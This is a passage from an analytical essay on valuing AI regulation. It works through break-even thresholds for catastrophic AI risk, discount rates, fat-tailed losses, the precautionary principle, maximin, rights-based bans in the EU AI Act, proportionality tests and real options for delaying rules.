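| Attack comes in 30 years, discounted at 3% | 1 in 5,900 |
| Attack comes in 30 years, discounted at 7% | 1 in 1,900 |
| One million deaths worldwide, counting only Americans | 1 in 570 |
| Rule also delays AI benefits worth $25 billion | 1 in 550 |

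The price put on a life affects the estimated harm less than the assumed death toll does. The health department's high figure for a life is about three times its low one, while plausible death tolls differ by a factor of thousands.

Two adjustments reduce the effect of discounting. The health department assumes that the value of a statistical life will grow by about 1.1% a year as earnings rise, which offsets more than a third of a 3% discount rate. Uncertainty about the right rate also lowers the effective rate over very long periods. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, a loss of $1 billion in 100 years is worth either $370 million or $1.2 million today, for an average of $185 million. A single rate of 1.7% would give the same result, even though the two rates average 4%. The Office of Management and Budget recommended declining long-term rates in 2023 partly for this reason.

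The row on worldwide deaths assumes that about 4% of the victims would be American. US analysts normally focus on effects on US citizens and residents, but the 2023 guidance allowed them to count people abroad in the main analysis in some cases, for instance if doing so might encourage other countries to regulate too. That exception could easily apply to AI, since a pathogen would cross borders.

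Counting future people lowers the threshold further. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, adds just one future generation as large as the present population and values each life in it at twice the remaining life of an average American adult. This triples the loss from extinction, so a rule needs to lower the probability by only a third as much. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, warn against going much further, because a government that treated the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly bad could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, which voters would not accept.

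Delay can cost far more than compliance. If AI brought benefits of $300 billion a year (an invented figure), a one-month delay would cost the $25 billion shown in the last row. Some of those benefits might be lives saved by new medicines, and an analyst should value each life at the same $14.2 million. In an earlier paper, Jones found that if AI reduced mortality, people might reasonably accept a relatively large risk that it would kill everyone. *The AI Dilemma* extends that model by adding the possibility that the economy also grows without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks.

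### The case that governments already spend too little

Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on catastrophe prevention, even if it gives no weight to future generations. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least five billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the combined chance at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade.

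They then propose a package of measures that would cost the US less than $400 billion over ten years, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, steps to reduce nuclear risk, and research on AI safety. They assume that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points:

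0.055% × 330 million = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

These assumptions are cautious. The $7 million value per life was the bottom of the transport department's range, 7% is the higher of the two standard discount rates, and the calculation treats all the lives as saved at the end of the decade. With a value of $11.8 million per life, a 3% rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

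The weak point is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of possible worlds that fit the evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and admit that they don't have space for a full defence. At their cautious prices, the package breaks even at about 0.06 percentage points, so its costs would exceed its benefits if its true effect were half what they assume.

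The package also has little bearing on AI regulation. Its itemised costs total about $320 billion, with up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance and most of the rest for preventing pandemics. At the same prices, the AI spending would break even if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes with which to check whether it would achieve this seemingly modest reduction. The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it can draw on past events. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, and Covid-19 cost the US $16 trillion by one estimate. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost.

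### How much of national income to spend on AI risk

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much a society should spend on reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. In his model, people give up some consumption now to improve their chance of surviving a single dangerous moment about ten years away. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk that remains, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones first tries rough values:

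0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Jones gets the 180 by dividing $10 million, his value of a life, by average yearly consumption of about $56,000. These values suggest spending about 1.8% of GDP. In the full model, η depends on how much people spend. Jones assumes that the risk is 1% if nobody acts, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best share rises to 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

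| Assumption | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Every figure in the table is very large. For comparison, the US lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Jones concedes that this doesn't show that 4% was the right amount.

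He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, drawing the initial risk from between 0% and 2%. The average result was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations the best amount was zero. Spending nothing is best when the first dollar buys too little safety, which is roughly when:

effectiveness × years × value of the removable risk < 1

Under the main assumptions, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the left side would be 0.6, and the optimal spending in the model would be zero. Nobody has measured how effective such spending is, so the average of 8.1% partly reflects the ranges that Jones chose.

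Jones's model can't be used to determine how strict AI rules should be, because it takes the development of AI as given and so leaves out both the losses and the benefits from slowing it down. Other models that Jones cites reach different conclusions about speed. Acemoglu and Lensman find that it can be best to adopt a powerful technology later if its harms are irreversible. Aschenbrenner and Trammell suggest that faster growth may be safer, because a richer society can spend more on protection and leave the dangerous period sooner.

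In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, noted the "huge uncertainty" about the model's inputs but argued that economists shouldn't abandon important problems because they lack data. That is a fair defence of building the model, but it is less helpful to an official who has to put one of its results in an impact assessment.

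### Where the probabilities come from

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe come from judgement. Ord's figure of 10% over the next century multiplies a 50% chance of human-level AI by a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Shulman and Thornley also cite Joseph Carlsmith, who put the risk above 10% by 2070, and a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the median estimate was 5%. Jones cites a later survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, in which the median was 5% or 10% depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording.

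Experience with a risk doesn't always produce agreement about its probability. One published estimate of the yearly chance that a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis leads to nuclear war between the US and Russia runs from 0.02% to 0.5%. The top of that range is 25 times the bottom, even though historians have studied close calls for decades.

Disagreements about the probability of the attack affect a breakeven calculation only if they are large enough. To break even, the $1 billion rule has to lower that probability by 1 in 14,200. If the probability is 5%, the rule has to remove about 0.14% of the risk, and if it is 10%, about 0.07%, both tiny reductions. If it is 1 in 1,000, the rule has to remove 7%, which is much harder. At 1 in 100,000, the rule would not break even if it eliminated the risk entirely.

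The effect of a particular rule is even less certain than the overall risk. An analyst could estimate it by multiplying the chance of catastrophe by the share of that chance that comes from developers the rule covers, and then by the fraction of this covered risk that the rule would remove. With invented figures:

5% × 20% × 1% = 1 in 10,000

5% × 10% × 0.5% = 1 in 40,000

The rule passes on the first set of figures but fails on the second. Both sets start from the same 5%, so a better survey of experts would not settle whether the rule passes. It would be more useful to find out which developers pose the risk and whether the required safeguards work, for instance by having testers try to get around them.

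The death toll is uncertain too. For cases with two unknowns, the Office of Management and Budget suggested a table that shows which combinations break even. The table below gives the expected benefit of the $1 billion rule, with the combinations that cover its cost in bold.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Cut of 1 in 1,000 | Cut of 1 in 10,000 | Cut of 1 in 100,000 | Cut of 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
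| 10,000 | $142m | $14m | $1.4m | $0.1m |
| 100,000 | **$1.4bn** | $142m | $14m | $1.4m |
| 1 million | **$14bn** | **$1.4bn** | $142m | $14m |
| 10 million | **$142bn** | **$14bn** | **$1.4bn** | $142m |
| 330 million | **$4.7tn** | **$469bn** | **$47bn** | **$4.7bn** |

Ministers can use such a table without agreeing on a single estimate. A minister who thinks the rule would lower the probability of a catastrophe by at most 1 in 100,000 should support it only if the catastrophe would kill at least seven million people.

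### Losses that never add up to a total

A catastrophe could have many possible sizes, not just the one assumed so far, and an analyst has to add up the expected losses from all of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a $1 billion loss, and each loss ten times larger is one-tenth as likely. The $1 billion loss adds $100 million to the total, the $10 billion loss adds another $100 million, and so on, so the total grows without limit. If each tenfold larger loss were only one-hundredth as likely, the amounts would be $100 million, $10 million, $1 million and so on, and the total would approach about $111 million.

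A distribution has a fat tail when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get more extreme. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that ignorance makes tails fatter. With few or no past disasters to learn from, analysts have to allow for the possibility that extreme outcomes are fairly likely. Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach having nothing. Under these conditions the expected loss can be infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem. Cost-benefit analysis then can't identify a best policy, because almost any sacrifice seems worthwhile.

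Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, showed with a simpler version that a fat tail is not enough. Suppose the probability of very low consumption, c, is proportional to cᵏ, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail, and let α measure how quickly an extra dollar gains value as people get poorer. The expected loss is finite only if:

k + 2 > α

The loss is finite when k = 1.5 and α = 2.5, but infinite when k = 1 and α = 3.5. The result therefore depends on a technical assumption, supported by little evidence, about how people value money when they have almost none.

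Nordhaus thought that assumption unrealistic. It implies that the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision. He noted that societies tolerate tiny risks of total disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive. Robert Pindyck, another economist, argued in a 2011 symposium that the expected loss is finite even with a fat tail if there is a limit to how much an extra dollar can be worth.

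Weitzman had already set a limit of this kind in the 2009 paper, using something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. The result depends heavily on how high that value is. In the example where every step adds $100 million, stopping at a loss of $1 quadrillion gives a total of $700 million, and stopping at $10 quadrillion gives $800 million. With a slightly fatter tail, in which each tenfold larger loss is one-fifth as likely, each step adds twice as much as the one before, and the largest loss contributes more than all the others combined. Weitzman (2011), in the same symposium as Pindyck, wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas about catastrophe than to the particular mathematics.

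Another of Nordhaus's objections matters more for AI rules. The theorem concerns the size of the expected loss and doesn't model how policies would change it. If no available policy can prevent the worst outcomes, they are the same with or without the policy and don't affect the comparison. A rule on American AI developers might make an engineered pandemic less likely but do nothing about a foreign developer that loses control of its AI. The second danger then shouldn't count towards the rule's benefit, however severe it is.

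If an assessment counts only people alive today, the loss from AI has an upper limit, which is the death of everyone. At $14.2 million each, the deaths of all 330 million Americans would come to about $4.7 quadrillion. The loss has no such limit if analysts also count every person who might ever live.

### Tiny probabilities and invented numbers

The $1 billion rule would break even by lowering the chance that all Americans die by 1 in 4.7 million. Few officials could say with confidence whether an AI rule would lower the risk by more or less than that, or at all. One government might ban publishing the weights of powerful AI models (the numbers that make a trained model work) to keep them from terrorists. Another might require developers to publish them so that more researchers could find dangerous flaws. Both governments could claim that their rules pass the break-even test, although at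 least one of the rules must be a mistake.

This objection is strongest when a rule passes only because the possible loss includes extinction. Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction in risk of 1 in 1,000, so their argument doesn't depend on such a tiny probability. An analyst can reduce the problem by first testing the rule on a smaller catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill 100,000 people, the $1 billion rule needs to lower its probability by about 1 in 1,400 to justify its cost. If safety tests and experts' estimates suggest that it would, the analyst doesn't need to include extinction. The analyst should also estimate how likely the rule is to backfire and subtract the expected harm from the benefit.

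A second complaint is that any such estimate is an invented number that makes a guess look scientific. But rejecting the $1 billion rule as too expensive also means guessing that it would lower the chance of a million deaths by less than 1 in 14,200. A government that distrusts all the probabilities could instead pick the option with the least bad worst case, an approach called maximin.

The main danger is that readers will forget how weak the numbers are. The net benefit of a catastrophe rule could be −$900 million or +$13 billion depending on a single guess, so an assessment shouldn't combine it with compliance costs into one total. It would be more honest to give a range of thresholds, with reasons to think the rule would or wouldn't meet them.

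### What official guidance and assessments say

In its 2023 guidance, the Office of Management and Budget suggested that when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown, agencies calculate how much a rule would need to reduce it to have positive net benefits, or to become better than the alternatives. It also said they might need to consider effects on future generations, and should not leave out an effect "simply because its estimation is highly uncertain", though they should be careful with very speculative ones.

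Another passage in the guidance also favours rules against catastrophe. Protection that helps most when everything else is going badly is worth more than its average benefit suggests, much as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. The guidance gave pandemic preparedness as a possible example and compared the effect to using a lower discount rate. The same reasoning would apply to AI safeguards that prevent a disaster on the scale of a pandemic.

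This guidance is no longer in force, and at least one agency has since moved away from pricing uncertain harms. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency announced it would stop putting a money value on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles because the values were uncertain, according to The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026). In effect, the agency valued those health effects at zero. If agencies treated AI the same way, they would also count the benefit of preventing a catastrophe as zero, since its value is far less certain than that of cleaner air.

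Neither the EU nor the UK assessment contains a calculation of this kind. The European Commission's 2021 list of benefits doesn't include catastrophe separately, so it could count only as part of safety. The options the Commission compared dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and legislators later added rules for general-purpose models.

The UK department could have calculated a break-even threshold for the existential risks it mentioned in 2023. Its later assessment of the Online Safety Act valued a year in full health at £71,385. Without discounting, a death that takes away 40 such years would be valued at about £2.9 million, and a catastrophe that killed one million people in the UK at about £2.9 trillion. The department's preferred plan, with a net cost of £351.1 million over ten years, would break even if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by about 1 in 8,100.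 The central AI regulator, at £7.51 billion, would need to lower it by about 1 in 380.

The central regulator would be worth its extra cost only if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 400 more than the preferred plan would. That is a high threshold, and the department might still have rejected the central regulator after calculating it. But the department would have had to explain why it thought a regulator with 300 staff and the power to ban AI systems could not meet that threshold.

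## Precaution, and rights treated as limits

A government that can neither price a harm nor estimate its probability still has to decide what to do. It can take precautions before the evidence is complete, or follow maximin and choose the option with the least bad worst case. It can also treat a right as a limit and forbid any practice that violates it, however much the practice earns. All three rules avoid pricing the harm but still end up requiring some comparison of gains and losses.

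### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known version of the precautionary principle comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. It applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage and calls only for cost-effective measures. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, notes that more than 20 definitions exist and classes the Rio version as weak, partly because of those two limits.

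A 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin produced a strong version of the precautionary principle. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, leaves out costs, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. An even stricter version would stop an activity until scientists show that the damage will not occur, which is a higher standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

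Suppose early studies suggest that companion chatbots, which imitate a friend, make some teenagers depressed. Under the weak version, a government could require age checks now if they are cheap compared with the likely harm. Under the strong version, the makers would have to show that the chatbots are safe before offering them to teenagers. Under the strictest version, probably no chatbot would qualify, because no study can rule out harm to every teenager.

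The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is closer to the weak version. Officials may invoke the principle only if they have identified a possible danger and a scientific evaluation has failed to settle how large it is. Any measure they then take should meet six conditions:

- It is proportionate to the chosen level of protection and doesn't aim for zero risk.
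- It treats comparable situations alike.
- It is consistent with measures already taken in similar fields.
- It rests on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting.
- Officials review it as the science develops.
- It can make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence.

Eight days before the communication appeared, the European federation of environmental groups urged the Commission not to hold back the precautionary principle for financial reasons, according to Agence Europe's *In a memorandum, the EEB sets out its concept of "precautionary principle"* (2000). The Commission kept the comparison of costs and benefits but defined it broadly. The comparison includes, for instance, whether the public would accept a measure, and it requires an economic cost-benefit analysis only where appropriate and feasible. The Commission also said that public health should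 carry more weight than economic considerations, but did not specify how much more.

The communication deals with dangers to the environment and to human, animal or plant health. It could cover a chatbot that depresses teenagers or an AI model that helps terrorists make a pathogen. Software that reads workers' faces fits less well, because the dispute about it is not mainly scientific.

EU law makes producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives prove their products safe before selling them. The European Commission described this as one way of applying the precautionary principle but refused to make it a general rule. The AI Act similarly requires makers of high-risk AI to show that it meets the legal requirements before they sell it. But most may do the checking themselves, so the burden is lighter than for a new medicine.

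### When precaution forbids every option

Sunstein, in *The Paralyzing Principle*, objects that there are risks on all sides, so a government that tried to guard against all of them would have to forbid every step, "including no step at all". For example, a ban on companion chatbots might take away the only thing some lonely teenagers talk to, and if a possible harm is enough reason to forbid something, this one would rule out the ban.

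Defenders of strong precaution can reply that the maker profits from the product and holds the data that could show whether it is safe, so the maker should carry the burden of proof. This is a good reason to make firms pay for studies, but it doesn't settle what the government should do while it waits for the results, since both allowing the product and withholding it may hurt people in the meantime.

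Kaivanto's answer is to compare two mistakes: restricting a harmless technology and permitting a harmful one. In his model, which he borrows from signal detection theory, officials should restrict the technology if:

L > (chance it is harmless ÷ chance it is harmful) × (cost of a mistaken restriction ÷ cost of a mistaken permission)

L measures the strength of the evidence. It is 5, for example, if the study results would be five times as likely with a harmful technology as with a harmless one. Suppose officials start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the chatbots are harmful. Unnecessary age checks would cost £10 million, and leaving harmful chatbots unrestricted would cost £900 million (all invented figures):

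(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (£10 million ÷ £900 million) = 0.1

Officials should then require the checks even if the evidence points towards safety, unless it does so by ten to one or more. For a complete ban that would cost £900 million if mistaken, the threshold would be 9, and they would need strong evidence of harm. The same studies could therefore justify an age check but not a ban, which is why Kaivanto wants governments to name a specific measure before they appeal to precaution.

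This brings cost-benefit reasoning back in, since officials need a probability and two costs. But it is a form of breakeven analysis, so rough estimates are enough. If the evidence points neither way (L = 1), the age checks are worthwhile as long as a mistaken permission would cost more than £90 million. Officials don't have to establish whether the true figure is £200 million or £2 billion.

Strong precaution avoids the calculation only by refusing to trade the harm against anything. In the formula, this means treating the harm from mistaken permission as infinite, so the threshold for restriction falls to zero and officials restrict the technology whatever the evidence. Kaivanto finds the same refusal on the pro-innovation side. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argued in 2019 that speculative concerns should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI.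 Evidence cannot bring the two sides closer if one won't put a finite value on safety and the other won't put one on innovation.

### Maximin and its conditions

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, explains maximin with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either earn you $100 or get you shot. Option B will either earn you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, B seems the sensible choice because its worst outcome is much milder.

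Gardiner took his conditions for using the rule from the philosopher John Rawls. The rule applies when nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes, the person choosing cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could end in a disaster that one could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the disaster must be a realistic threat.

A halt to all advanced AI would fail the condition about gains. Sunstein expects that eliminating the worst cases for AI would also forfeit extraordinary benefits in money, health and safety. A duty to protect a dangerous model's weights from thieves comes much closer to meeting all the conditions, because the developer can still sell access to the model. Maximin therefore makes a better case for cheap safeguards against catastrophe than for broad bans.

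Critics find the maximin rule trivial if it applies only when safety costs almost nothing, since hardly anyone would object to removing a danger for free. When safety is expensive, the rule can give absurd results because it ignores probabilities. In one of Sunstein's examples, allowing a new technology rather than banning it would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin favours the ban. If those are the only two possible outcomes, allowing the technology has the higher expected value unless the loss is more than 99.5% likely.

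Defenders of maximin usually say that it is meant for cases in which nobody can assign probabilities. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that such cases exist, arguing that people's choices always imply some probability. Sunstein replies that one could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors respond to cars and strangers, but nobody would conclude that the dogs know the odds. He accepts, though, that complete ignorance is rare in regulation. If officials can say that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1% and 5%, they don't need maximin. A rule that would remove the danger is worth adopting if it costs less than 1% of the loss, because the chance is at least 1%.

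Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, says the maximin rule is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", with some exceptions. One is when the worst case is very bad and not improbable, though ordinary cost-benefit analysis may also recommend eliminating it. He later advises asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what society would lose by ruling it out. He calls this a crude form of cost-benefit balancing that works without probabilities.

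Maximin gives no answer when every option's worst case is equally terrible. Faster AI development might help terrorists start a pandemic, while slower development might leave the world without the vaccine to stop one. A government that can't rank those two disasters may do better to keep its decision reversible.

### Practices forbidden whatever they earn

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans eight kinds of practice, including social scoring, software that exploits vulnerable people, and the mass collection of face images from the internet for recognition databases. A firm can't escape the ban by proving that its profits exceed the harm. An analyst who follows the same principle would leave those profits out of the calculation, but in 2023 the UK department counted the lost profits of banned systems as a cost.

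The European Commission applied this reasoning to recruitment software, which it did not want to ban. In its 2021 assessment, it considered a case in which such software would be profitable only if the maker did not have to stop it from discriminating against women. In such a case, the Commission wrote, respect for the right "prevails over the loss of economic activity". It did not estimate the loss, and this reasoning did not require it to.

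The Commission then added that the limited cost of compliance was very unlikely to keep recruitment software off the European market. Putting the right to equal treatment first therefore seemed to require little sacrifice. A harder case would be diagnostic software that finds more cancers than doctors do in both sexes, but improves detection much more for men than for women. Banning it until it worked equally well for both would protect equal treatment but lead to more deaths, including among women. A rule that the right always prevails would require the ban, which is an unattractive result.

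Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, question whether AI that systematically violates rights counts as innovation. Two of the four authors work for companies in the Adevinta group, which runs online marketplaces. If such AI isn't innovation, a rule that stops it doesn't reduce innovation. But changing the definition doesn't remove the financial losses, since the maker still loses income and employers still lose a cheap tool. A better reason to disregard the lost profits is that nobody was entitled to earn them by discriminating.

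### The proportionality test

Most rights are not absolute. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a government may limit a right if the limit has a basis in law, leaves the core of the right intact and is proportionate. Suppose police want to use live facial recognition in a railway station to find an abducted child. The usual test of proportionality has four steps:

1. **Legitimate aim:** the purpose must be important enough to limit a right at all. Finding the child clearly is.
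2. **Suitability:** the measure must help to achieve the aim. The system has to be able to recognise the child in a crowd.
3. **Necessity:** no less intrusive measure would work as well. If officers with a photograph would be just as likely to find the child, the police should use them instead.
4. **Balance:** the benefit must justify the intrusion. The chance of finding the child has to outweigh the scanning of every passenger's face.

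The police must pass every step. If the system can't recognise children reliably, they fail the second step, and nobody has to weigh the child's safety against the passengers' privacy. Only the last step resembles a cost-benefit comparison, and even there the judge doesn't convert either side into money. The police also have to justify the intrusion, whereas a cost-benefit calculation places that burden on neither side.

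The AI Act builds this kind of reasoning into its ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places, which has exceptions for a few purposes, including the search for abducted people. The police normally need advance permission from a court or an independent authority, which must be satisfied that the use is necessary and proportionate.

Courts can also use the test to strike down a system that is already running. Eguiluz and colleagues cite a 2020 Dutch ruling against SyRI, a system the government used to flag people for possible welfare fraud. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but ruled against the system because people could not check how it worked and the law behind it did not fairly balance that aim against their privacy.

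Businesses also have rights under the Charter, so the proportionality test can count against regulation. The Commission found that strict rules for high-risk AI limited the freedom to conduct a business no more than necessary, but that the same rules for all AI might limit it disproportionately. This gave it a legal reason to reject the broader option, in addition to the scores in its comparison table. But a proportionality test needs evidence about harm, even if it doesn't need a price, and the Commission reached its conclusion in two short paragraphs without estimating the harm that low-risk systems do.

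### Where to draw the line

An inspector can't yet apply the principle that hiring software must not discriminate. Suppose a program shortlists 20% of the men who apply and 19% of the women. The gap could come from chance, a difference in qualifications or bias. Someone has to decide how large a gap the employer must explain. A stricter threshold will produce more false alarms and higher costs, so critics of the rights approach can argue that the right has a price after all.

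Lawmakers can define discrimination by whether a gap in outcomes between groups has a good job-related reason, and let cost affect only how often anyone checks. Cost then doesn't change what counts as discrimination, but fewer checks mean that more of it goes unnoticed, so the budget still affects how much protection people get.

Even the bans have thresholds and exceptions. The Commission's 2021 proposal prohibited manipulative AI only if it was likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The final ban on inferring workers' emotions makes an exception for medical and safety reasons. It also doesn't count tiredness as an emotion, so an airline may use a system that detects when a pilot is getting tired.

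The Act relies mostly on balancing for AI that it doesn't ban. It sorts systems into tiers by risk and puts the heaviest duties on the high-risk tier. When the Commission drew up its list of high-risk uses, it considered how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, and whether they could avoid the system or undo the damage. It acknowledged that risk is continuous, running "from zero to extremely high", so two similar systems on either side of a tier boundary can face very different duties.

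Concern about burdens also influenced the tiers. The 2021 list included software that judges creditworthiness, but exempted systems that small-scale users developed for their own use. A person unfairly refused a loan by a small lender suffers the same wrong as one unfairly refused by a big bank. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to save small firms money or focus on lenders that affect more people, but not if equal treatment is a limit that costs can't override.

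### Whether to treat rights violations as risks

Critics of the tiers argue that lawmakers should not treat violations of rights as risks to manage. Kaminski argues that risk regulation tends to overlook harms that are hard to count, and that it can make policy choices look technical. If a committee of engineers writes the standard for acceptable bias in hiring software, it makes a political decision that may look like a measurement. She also points out that risk regulation usually doesn't compensate the people harmed.

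Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, shares the worry about standards and argues that standards bodies are the wrong ones to deal with fundamental rights. He sees the Act as a political compromise like earlier ones, in which lawmakers tolerated exploding steam engines, and later limited internet companies' liability for illegal content, because they expected large benefits from a young technology. He wants clearer principles written specifically for AI, and thinks fundamental rights impact assessments can keep the Act from becoming merely a safety law. He thus objects to basing the law mainly on risk, but doesn't reject every use of risk assessment.

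The wording of the final Act supports part of this criticism. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, the same two factors used to calculate an expected loss. Makers of high-risk AI must reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk is "acceptable". A firm can therefore conclude that some remaining risk of discrimination is acceptable, even though discrimination is illegal.

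Ranking systems by risk, as the Act does, helps authorities decide where to look first, since they can't inspect every product and a violation is only a possibility until someone uses the system. This approach is harder to defend once a violation is known. Suppose one hiring program has a 1% chance of containing a fault that would wrongly reject 1,000 women, and another is certain to wrongly reject ten. The expected number of wrongful rejections is ten in both cases, so someone who considers only risk would treat the programs alike. Someone who sees equal treatment as a limit could let an employer use the first program after testing, but would insist on fixing the second before anyone uses it. An impact assessment can reflect that difference by listing known violations separately from possible ones and not offsetting the known ones against savings.

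## Waiting, trial periods and review clauses

A government can collect evidence before deciding on a rule, or adopt the rule for a trial period, much as an employer that suspects a fault in its hiring software can test the program before relying on it. The freedom to change course later is known as a "real option", and analysts can estimate its value.

### Regulate now or wait a year

Suppose a government is considering a safety rule for companion chatbots that would cost firms £100 million. There is a 50% chance that the chatbots do serious harm, in which case the rule would prevent £40 million of damage in its first year and £200 million afterwards. Otherwise it would prevent nothing. A study will settle the question in a year. (All the figures are invented, and the sums ignore discounting.)

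Regulate now: 50% × (£40m + £200m) − £100m = £20 million

Wait, then regulate only if the harm is serious: 50% × (£200m − £100m) = £50 million

Waiting is worth £30 million more than regulating now, because it avoids a 50% chance of wasting £100 million in exchange for a 50% chance of allowing £40 million of damage. An assessment that compared the rule only with doing nothing would still recommend regulating now.

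This result depends on the rule being hard to undo. If firms spent only £10 million in the first year and the other £90 million later, the government could regulate now and repeal the rule if the study found no serious harm:

50% × (£240m − £100m) − 50% × £10m = £65 million

Regulating now would then be the better choice. It is also better if the harm is hard to undo. Suppose a year without the rule made £80 million of the later damage unavoidable, for instance because some teenagers' depression became chronic. Waiting would be worth only £10 million:

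50% × (£120m − £100m) = £10 million

In general, waiting is better if:

(1 − p) × K > p × H

Here p is the chance that the harm is serious, K is what firms would spend during the first year and could not get back, and H is the damage that a year's delay would allow, including any lasting effects.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, lists three conditions for a delay to count as a real option: a credible right to act later, a limited loss in the meantime, and a later decision that matters. If the chatbot study never appears, the government faces the same uncertainty a year later with less to gain, and the rule's expected value is zero (50% × £200m − £100m = £0). If the study does appear but the government might ignore it, the £50 million expected value of waiting falls in proportion to the chance that the government will act on bad news. In the original example,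 waiting then beats regulating now only if that chance is above 40%.

### Giving ministers a power to use later

In the UK, an Act of Parliament can let ministers add detailed rules later through secondary legislation. Cave and Gibson (2023), in *Primary and secondary legislation*, treat such a power as a real option. In their example, a measure costs £125 million and is equally likely to bring benefits of £200 million or £80 million. They value these benefits at £120 million today, so adopting the measure at once loses £5 million. If ministers can wait for evidence and act only if the benefits will be £200 million, the result is a gain of either £75 million or nothing, and the power is worth £27.4 million today.

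Cave and Gibson calculate the £27.4 million using a method from finance. They work out which mix of bonds and a risky asset would pay the same sums in the same circumstances, and use the price of that mix. But no traded asset tracks the number of people wrongly rejected by hiring software. Cave and Gibson suggest treating the measure as if investors could trade it, which would still require valuing the harm.

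The plastic bag charge is a real case of learning in stages. In October 2015 the government made large shops charge 5p for each bag. Use of the bags fell by more than 95%, and in May 2021 the government raised the charge to 10p and extended it to all retailers.

The drawback of flexible powers is that Parliament barely checks how ministers use them. About 80% of the secondary legislation they make becomes law automatically unless either House objects. The House of Commons last blocked an instrument in 1979, and one debate lasted only 22 seconds. An AI law that let ministers add safeguards quickly might let them remove safeguards just as quickly. An assessment that counts the value of flexibility should also mention that risk.

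### Gibson and Tang's proposals for AI

Cave and Gibson found that UK impact assessments rarely use real options. Gibson is well placed to know, having chaired the Regulatory Policy Committee since April 2021 (*Stephen Gibson*, his official biography). He and Winston Tang applied the idea to AI in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The paper starts from the concerns that might lead a government to regulate, considers quantitative and qualitative methods, and proposes principles for a robust regulatory framework.

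They recommend caution where the risk is nearly existential, and they also propose a standard metric of regulatory risk, drawing on environmental regulation. Climate analysts convert methane and other gases into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to add them up. A common unit for AI harms would have helped the UK department in 2023, when it put biased recruitment and deepfakes in the same row of its table. But the climate conversion rests largely on physics, whereas deciding how many deepfakes are as bad as one wrongful rejection is a value judgement. Whoever designed the metric would have to publish and defend the weight given to each harm.

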